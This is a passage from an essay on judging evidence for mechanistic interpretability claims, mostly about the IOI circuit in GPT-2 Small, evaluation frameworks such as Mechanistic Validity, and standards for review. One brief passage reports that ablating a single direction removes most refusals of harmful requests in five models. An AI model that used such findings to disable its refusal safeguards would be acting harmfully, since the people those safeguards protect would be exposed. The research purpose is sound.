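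He and colleagues tested the theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. They copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token from one prompt into another with a different answer. They counted the swap as a success if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. Before each test they registered the claim, such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", and a prediction of how many interventions the test would need. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% interval for 89% of them, so the intervals were a little wide.

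A pilot study had already suggested that each of the tested claims was correct, and He and colleagues ran only the tests that fitted their budget. The high success rate therefore does not mean that most published circuit claims are true.

The wording of a claim greatly affects how much evidence it needs. A single example is enough to show that "at most three heads suffice," but showing that "no smaller set suffices" requires evidence against every smaller set. Testing these sets took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. Both claims held in six of the 16 combinations of model and task, which established the exact number of heads needed in those six.

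Researchers more often try many sets on one batch of prompts and report whether the best score passes the threshold. Chance inflates the best of many scores, so when the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Even a certified claim may explain little about how the model works. GPT-2 Small needs only three heads to pass this test on IOI because, as in Asiaee's experiments, the copied outputs already include the contributions of earlier heads. He and colleagues also examined refusal in five models, where removing one direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. They conclude that refusal depends on one direction, but the experiment shows only that removing that direction is enough to prevent most refusals, and removing a different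 one might work too.

### Circuits for common and rare words

Explanations that make the same predictions on one set of prompts may make different predictions on another, so changing the prompts can help test them. It can also produce circuits that look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task described earlier, in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced the 75 circuits.

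The circuits for different frequency bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms by running each circuit on every band. A specialised circuit should do best on its own band, but they found no reliable advantage there. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. They use the term "phantom specialisation" for this mismatch, in which differences in edges could suggest separate mechanisms but the circuits function alike.

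A test that finds no difference might be unable to detect one, so the same analysis was also tried on small transformers trained on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the analysis detected both the structural and the functional difference. In the copying study, however, it could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The circuits also do not distinguish token positions or individual features, so the models could still specialise at those levels.

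This result depends on testing only the selected edges. The looser test described earlier adds so many connections that nearly any circuit may do well on every band, which would make the comparison weak evidence about the edges.

### The IOI circuit on changed sentences

An earlier example repeated both names to distinguish Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which removes every repeated name, from a rival that removes the giver. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-2 Small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 200 sentences of each type. They also tested sentences in which the correct name occurs three times.

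| Occurrences of the correct name | Full model, logit difference | 26-head circuit, logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Neither algorithm fits the full model well. If GPT-2 Small removed every repeated name, it should have no preference when both names occur twice. If it removed the giver, repeating the other name should make no difference. With both names repeated, the logit difference falls by about 40%, to 2.118, but still favours the right name. "Mary" gets about 89% of the probability that the two names share, compared with 97% on the original sentences.

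The circuit does much better than the model on the new sentences, but Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers test the circuit. The original circuit includes a path to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences never repeat "Mary". To run the circuit alone, researchers replace every path outside it with an average. The circuit therefore receives the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so the ablation in effect supplies the answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary".

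Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's faithfulness on these sentences to 0.765. For sentences with three mentions, 20 extra edges brought it to 0.778. The new circuits contain all 26 original heads, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Keeping every head is less surprising given that they built the new circuits by adding to the old one, but a new path-patching search also found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-2 Small uses these heads on both kinds of sentence. It also suggests that the original list of connections is incomplete and that the three-step algorithm doesn't describe what the model does in general.

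How the model chooses between two repeated names is still unclear. It does better when the correct name comes first, and head 2.2, a previous token head, favours whichever name appears first. Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the answer is usually right.

Even the original templates may involve more than one mechanism at a finer level of detail. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAE features to compare sentences beginning "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". The feature circuits agreed closely with the known attention heads, but the two name orders produced subtly different circuits. Franco and colleagues, whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into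 families. An average over both name orders could therefore describe a circuit that the model uses for neither.

### Other seeds, training stages and models

Equally accurate models from different training runs may still differ internally. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 Small needed three heads to transfer the answer, while each of the other models needed two. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

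One of the models went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. The count changes whenever the best pair's success rate crosses 95%, so a drop from 95.1% to 94.9% would be enough to raise it from two to three without any major reorganisation. Reporting the best pair's success rate at each stage would show whether the mechanism had changed much.

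Model size does not predict the number of heads either. Within one family of models that all recalled capitals almost perfectly, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' 2024 finding that IOI circuits were consistent across Pythia models of different sizes, since models can divide the same kinds of work among different numbers of heads.

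Researchers can also compare subspaces instead of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied IOI in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. In each model, it extracted a "core", a subspace that controls the answer, and tested it on 27 new sentence frames with 40 new names. Intervening on the core reversed the answer in all six models, whereas intervening on the direction of greatest variation in the activations never did.

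The cores lie at two places, the repeated name and the last token. In five of the models, removing the smallest core at only one place left much of the ability to tell the names apart, with scores from 0.72 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Removing it at both places lowered the scores to 0.55 or less. The two places therefore behave somewhat like A and B in the model with two routes.

Reversing the answer shows that each model has a subspace with this kind of control. This result alone is weaker evidence that the models run the same algorithm, because different algorithms could each end in a small subspace that determines the name. The size of a core also depends on a cutoff. In nearly every case, the importance of successive dimensions declined smoothly, with no gap to mark where the core ends.

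### What has to stay the same

The theory of transportability, which Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed, specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. In a simple case, the two settings contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions:

effect in new setting = sum over kinds of prompt of (share in new setting × effect measured for that kind)

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 3 when the correct name comes first and by 1 when it comes second. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 2. In a new dataset where the correct name comes first in 90% of sentences, the predicted average effect is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, even though the head works exactly as before.

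This calculation requires that the effect for each kind of prompt be the same in both settings, and that the original experiment covered every kind that occurs in the new setting. The sentences that repeat both names fail the second requirement because Wang and colleagues found their circuit using sentences that repeat only one name. Reweighting their results could not have predicted what happens when both repeat. The first requirement can fail even when the requests are identical. For example, the same steering strength had different effects in chat and in agent use.

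Joshi and colleagues regard failed model edits as a predictable result of leaving such assumptions unexamined. But whether transportability criteria can predict where an edit will work is still an open question. Meanwhile, a researcher can list the differences between the old and new settings that might change the effect, such as name order or the number of repetitions, and measure the effect separately for each. If the effect varies a lot, the researcher should not expect the average to carry over.

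Moving to another model is harder still, since head 9.9 in that model need not correspond to head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. A claim about a role can still be carried over and tested. For instance, in all six GPT-2 models that He and colleagues compared, some set of at most three heads at the last token can transfer the answer in more than 90% of cases. This claim doesn't specify which heads they are or how they do it.

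## Judging the evidence as a whole

The tests of the IOI circuit give mixed results, and a reviewer who has to accept or reject the claim needs a way to combine them.

### The Mechanistic Validity framework

The Mechanistic Validity website describes in detail one way to judge the evidence as a whole. Its home page names no authors, and no journal or conference paper seems to accompany it, so it counts as an unreviewed proposal.

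The framework has 27 criteria, grouped under five kinds of validity. For construct validity, a reviewer checks whether the claim could be refuted, whether the components' weights fit their proposed roles and whether the circuit is specific to its task. Measurement validity covers repeatability, comparison with a baseline and calibration on known cases. The criteria for internal validity include necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and those for external validity include graded response, side effects and results in other models. For interpretive validity, the reviewer checks whether the description goes beyond the evidence and whether rival explanations remain.

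Each group depends on the ones before it. For example, an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.48 is weak causal evidence if a random direction scores 0.44. Mechanistic Validity is inconsistent about how strictly to apply this order. It allows researchers to work on several groups at once, provided the verdict lists what is missing, but its *Dependency Order* recommends testing other models only after the internal evidence has reached the third of five tiers.

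Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines the tiers by their minimum evidence, and each tier also requires everything in the tiers before it:

| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined construct, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same number |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, replication, and a reliable metric with a published reference point |
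| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and the same mechanism on new kinds of prompt or in another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component, a confirmed new prediction and a tested boundary |

Two further verdicts are not part of this ladder. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. A claim's weakest type of validity limits how high it can be rated, so a claim based on unreliable measurements stays at "proposed" however good the other evidence is. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires each verdict to include the model, the task and the types of validity that nobody has addressed.

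The Mechanistic Validity site applies its tiers inconsistently. One part places "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but the site's *Case Studies* puts a small transformer trained on modular addition in that tier. The greater-than circuit is in the third tier in one place and the second in another. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Having several people rate the same claims independently, as Lin and Liu did for disclosure, would show how often this happens.

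### The audit of the IOI circuit

The site's audit of the IOI circuit, *Case Study*, gives these ratings:

| Type of validity | Passed | Partial | Weak or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability, structural plausibility | Minimality, convergent validity | Task specificity |
| Measurement | Baseline separation | Invariance, construct coverage | Reliability, sensitivity, calibration |
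| Internal | Necessity, sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity, confound control |
| External | Effect magnitude | Graded response, robustness | Intervention reach, selectivity, other architectures |
| Interpretive | Level declaration, match of level to evidence, narrative coherence | Honesty about scope | Exclusion of alternatives |

Structural plausibility means that the weights fit the proposed roles. Invariance means that the measurement works the same way on different kinds of prompt, and sensitivity means that it can distinguish the proposed circuit from a slightly different one. The overall verdict is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported", although the framework's rules do not allow a verdict between tiers.

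Several entries in the audit do not match the original paper. In two places, the audit reports 87% as the loss from removing the circuit, but that figure is the circuit's published faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also report 87% as the worst incompleteness score. The audit omits this result, which counts against the circuit.

The audit also credits the paper with a baseline of random components, but the baseline in the main text is the 13-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues chose by hand. Shi and colleagues later compared the IOI circuit with random circuits, and the results largely favoured the IOI circuit. The ratings for baseline separation and necessity are therefore defensible, but the audit does not cite the evidence that supports them.

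According to the audit, removing head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that removing all three name movers lowers it by only 5%, or about 0.18. The larger number may be the head's direct effect, before other heads compensate.

Another error makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The audit describes the link from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads as only an inference from the order of the layers. But Wang and colleagues found the duplicate token and induction heads by patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads' values, which determine what those heads pass on. When they then altered the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from altering it in the S-inhibition heads themselves.

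### Filling the empty cells

Specificity is the most important gap, because it appears in the audit under three names (task specificity, specificity and selectivity) and blocks the third tier. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) partly fills it. In one experiment on GPT-2, researchers ablated edges one at a time to find separate circuits for IOI and sequence completion. Run alone, the IOI circuit scored 0.14 on sequence completion, and the sequence circuit scored −0.15 on IOI. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

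These are newly discovered circuits, not the 26 heads. The experiment also tests what a circuit can do alone, not what the model loses without it. If both tasks needed the same head, that head could belong to both circuits. Each circuit would still fail at the other task because it lacked that task's other components, but removing the IOI circuit would impair the model's performance on both tasks.

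Other researchers have begun to study graded interventions on this task. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) describes patches to heads in GPT-2 Small at several doses and a patch in the opposite direction. It also measures how much patching changes the model's predictions at other positions in the same sentence, which is a narrower check for side effects than testing another task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a dose-based account of self-repair on heads from the published circuit. Wang and colleagues had already assigned those heads their roles, so the researchers could not choose heads to suit their theory.

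The next table collects the evidence on the criteria that the audit lists as untested. Some of this evidence was already in the original paper.

| Criterion | Evidence | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity and selectivity | A newly found IOI circuit does poorly on sequence completion | Partly tested; no test of other tasks after removing the 26 heads |
| Confound control | Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness with several kinds of ablation | Tested; the score depends on the method |
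| Intervention reach | Inverting the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name | Tested; the signal controls the answer |
| Other architectures | Studies of other models found IOI circuits or subspaces that control the answer | Partly tested; the number of heads varies |
| Reliability | Méloux and colleagues' automatic searches on resampled prompts overlapped by 0.67 | Partly tested; this is not the reliability of the 87% |
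| Sensitivity | The 13-head circuit matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit | Tested; faithfulness favours the less complete circuit |
| Calibration | Researchers tested circuit searches on networks with a simplified IOI circuit built in | Partly tested; success there did not predict success on GPT-2 Small |

None of this would move the circuit up a tier. The third tier requires specificity, and under Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* a claim drops back to the second tier if its sufficiency depends on the ablation method. Yet the same page gives a sample verdict of "mechanistically supported" for the three name movers. That verdict includes an unsourced selectivity index of 14.2 against subject–verb agreement, although the audit lists that comparison as untested. It also attributes the 87% to three heads, when the figure is for 26 heads.

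### Weighing evidence or finding the weakest link

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, gradient (whether more exposure goes with more disease), plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Mechanistic Validity cites Hill as a forerunner and acknowledges that he did not intend a checklist. But a rule under which one missing item limits the overall verdict departs from his approach. Hill did not require an exposure to be specific to one disease, for instance. Smoking's contribution to many other diseases is no reason to doubt that it causes lung cancer.

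The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the IOI circuit. Under the weakest-link rule, the claim is "causally suggestive", the same tier as a claim supported by one well-controlled ablation. A reviewer who followed Hill would also count the size of the effect, the many direct experiments, the copying behaviour of the name movers and the similar results in other models. That reviewer could reasonably conclude that GPT-2 Small uses these heads for IOI, while leaving open whether it also uses them for other tasks.

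Suppose a reviewer gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3. Three independent experiments then each produce a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 27 to 3, or a 90% chance. If the experiments instead share a flaw, so that the second and third add nothing, the odds rise only to 3 to 3, or 50%. The lack of a fourth experiment doesn't change either probability.

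Weighing the evidence fails when a claim depends on several conditions all holding. If four independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Even the weakest-link rule would overestimate this chance, at 90%.

The reviewer therefore has to decide what evidence the claim requires. The claim that GPT-2 Small uses these heads on indirect object identification (IOI) sentences does not require specificity, so missing evidence about other tasks should not limit the verdict. That evidence matters if the claim is that the heads are a mechanism dedicated to IOI. Both claims need reliable measurements, because every later inference uses them, so the weakest-link rule is right for reliability.

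Some systems fall between a single ladder and Hill's approach. GRADE, which doctors use to rate medical evidence, has four levels, and raters move evidence between them for stated reasons such as inconsistency or imprecision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating explanations* proposes judging interpretability explanations by several virtues drawn from four perspectives in the philosophy of science, which is closer to Hill's approach.

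### Principles, disclosure and shared guidelines

Hu and colleagues offer principles instead of tiers. They start from the premise that every inference depends on how the researcher measured, and add five principles:

1. The unit of explanation, such as a head or a feature, is itself a hypothesis.
2. A network may represent information that it does not use.
3. Showing that a component matters does not show what it does.
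4. Knowing what each component does is not enough to show how the components depend on one another.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit they started with.

A study may address only some of Hu and colleagues' principles, in any order, and return to earlier ones. He and colleagues found that equally accurate GPT-2 models needed two or three heads to transfer the answer. Under Mechanistic Validity, this variation would count against the consistency of a claim about particular heads. Under the last of Hu and colleagues' principles, it may be a reason to state the claim in terms of roles instead of heads. Because the principles set no minimum amount of evidence, they are more useful for choosing the next experiment than for deciding whether to accept a paper.

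Lin and Liu's proposal that papers disclose their identification assumptions is compatible with either approach. It gives reviewers a list of conditions to assess but no rule for combining them.

Lan and colleagues want the community to develop its guidelines on a shared platform, where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit into a paper. Anyone could propose a guideline and argue for it with evidence, and auditors could later adopt the ones that survive. They cite two precedents, GRADE and a 2001 reporting standard for gene-activity experiments. They also propose tracing each claim to the experiment or plot it depends on. Such a record could have exposed the audit's error about the 87%. The platform is still a proposal, and it would work only if researchers had a reason to contribute.

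### Objections to standards

A researcher can satisfy a checklist without producing strong evidence. To show specificity, for example, they could test a second task so easy that almost no ablation would disrupt it. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* claims that the framework cannot be gamed, because more evidence of one type cannot make up for the absence of another. This rule prevents one kind of gaming, but a researcher could still run a weak test for each type of evidence.

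Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be only one part of a review, since passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Stronger checks would also help. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI agents that examine a study's code and data as well as the paper, and these might catch mistakes like the unapplied condition in Pinto's code. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes harder controls, including matched prompts on which the mechanism should fail and a comparison with simple interventions of the same size. Someone who knows the task still has to judge whether the control was difficult enough.

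Another objection is that the thresholds are arbitrary. The third tier requires a reliability of 0.7, but nothing important changes between 0.69 and 0.71. The IOI circuit would pass a sufficiency test that required 85% faithfulness but fail one that required 90%. The best reply is that any yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off, and that researchers who set theirs in advance and report the score let readers apply a different one. These practices do not justify any particular cut-off, but they limit the damage a poor choice can do.

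Strict standards could also discourage exploratory work. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They had removed the name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads, and the model still worked. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from freedom, and want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. Mechanistic Validity allows for exploration in its lowest tier, which requires no causal evidence. A reviewer can then ask for more evidence for stronger claims, without asking every researcher to run every test. The advice to delay tests on other models until the third tier is harder to defend, since early results from another model may show that the original claim was about the wrong unit.

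Pragmatists, whose approach Barez and colleagues list as one of six orientations in the field, raise a deeper objection. They can argue that a detailed account of the mechanism is unnecessary if steering makes a model safer. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define "safer" and check that the test resembles real use. A benchmark may omit the cases in which steering fails.

This reply shows that pragmatists need some standards, but not that they need all of them. An engineer who claims only that an intervention reduces harmful answers needs evidence about dose, side effects and whether the effect holds under new conditions, but does not need to explain the algorithm. That evidence would not support a further claim about mechanism. Mechanistic Validity, for example, describes the knowledge-editing method ROME as a strong intervention with a weak account of the mechanism, so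 its success at changing a model's answers does not establish where the model stores facts.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by using it to predict when the model would fail. Because the model relies on detecting repeated names, they predicted that it would struggle if a natural extra sentence caused both names to be repeated. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones and 0.4% of controls in which the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. They acknowledge, however, that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. A practical result supports an explanation only to the extent that people would have been unlikely to achieve it without that explanation.

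### Standards without a regulator

A company must convince a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The regulator can demand more data, inspect the trials and refuse approval, so the company cannot decide for itself that a missing test was unnecessary. No comparable body judges interpretability claims. A conference can reject a paper, but the researchers can still publish it online, and nobody has to correct an audit that contains errors. Lan and colleagues note that the field has no widely enforced standards, and they leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them. For now, researchers have to meet a standard only when reviewers, funders or the people who use a result insist on it.
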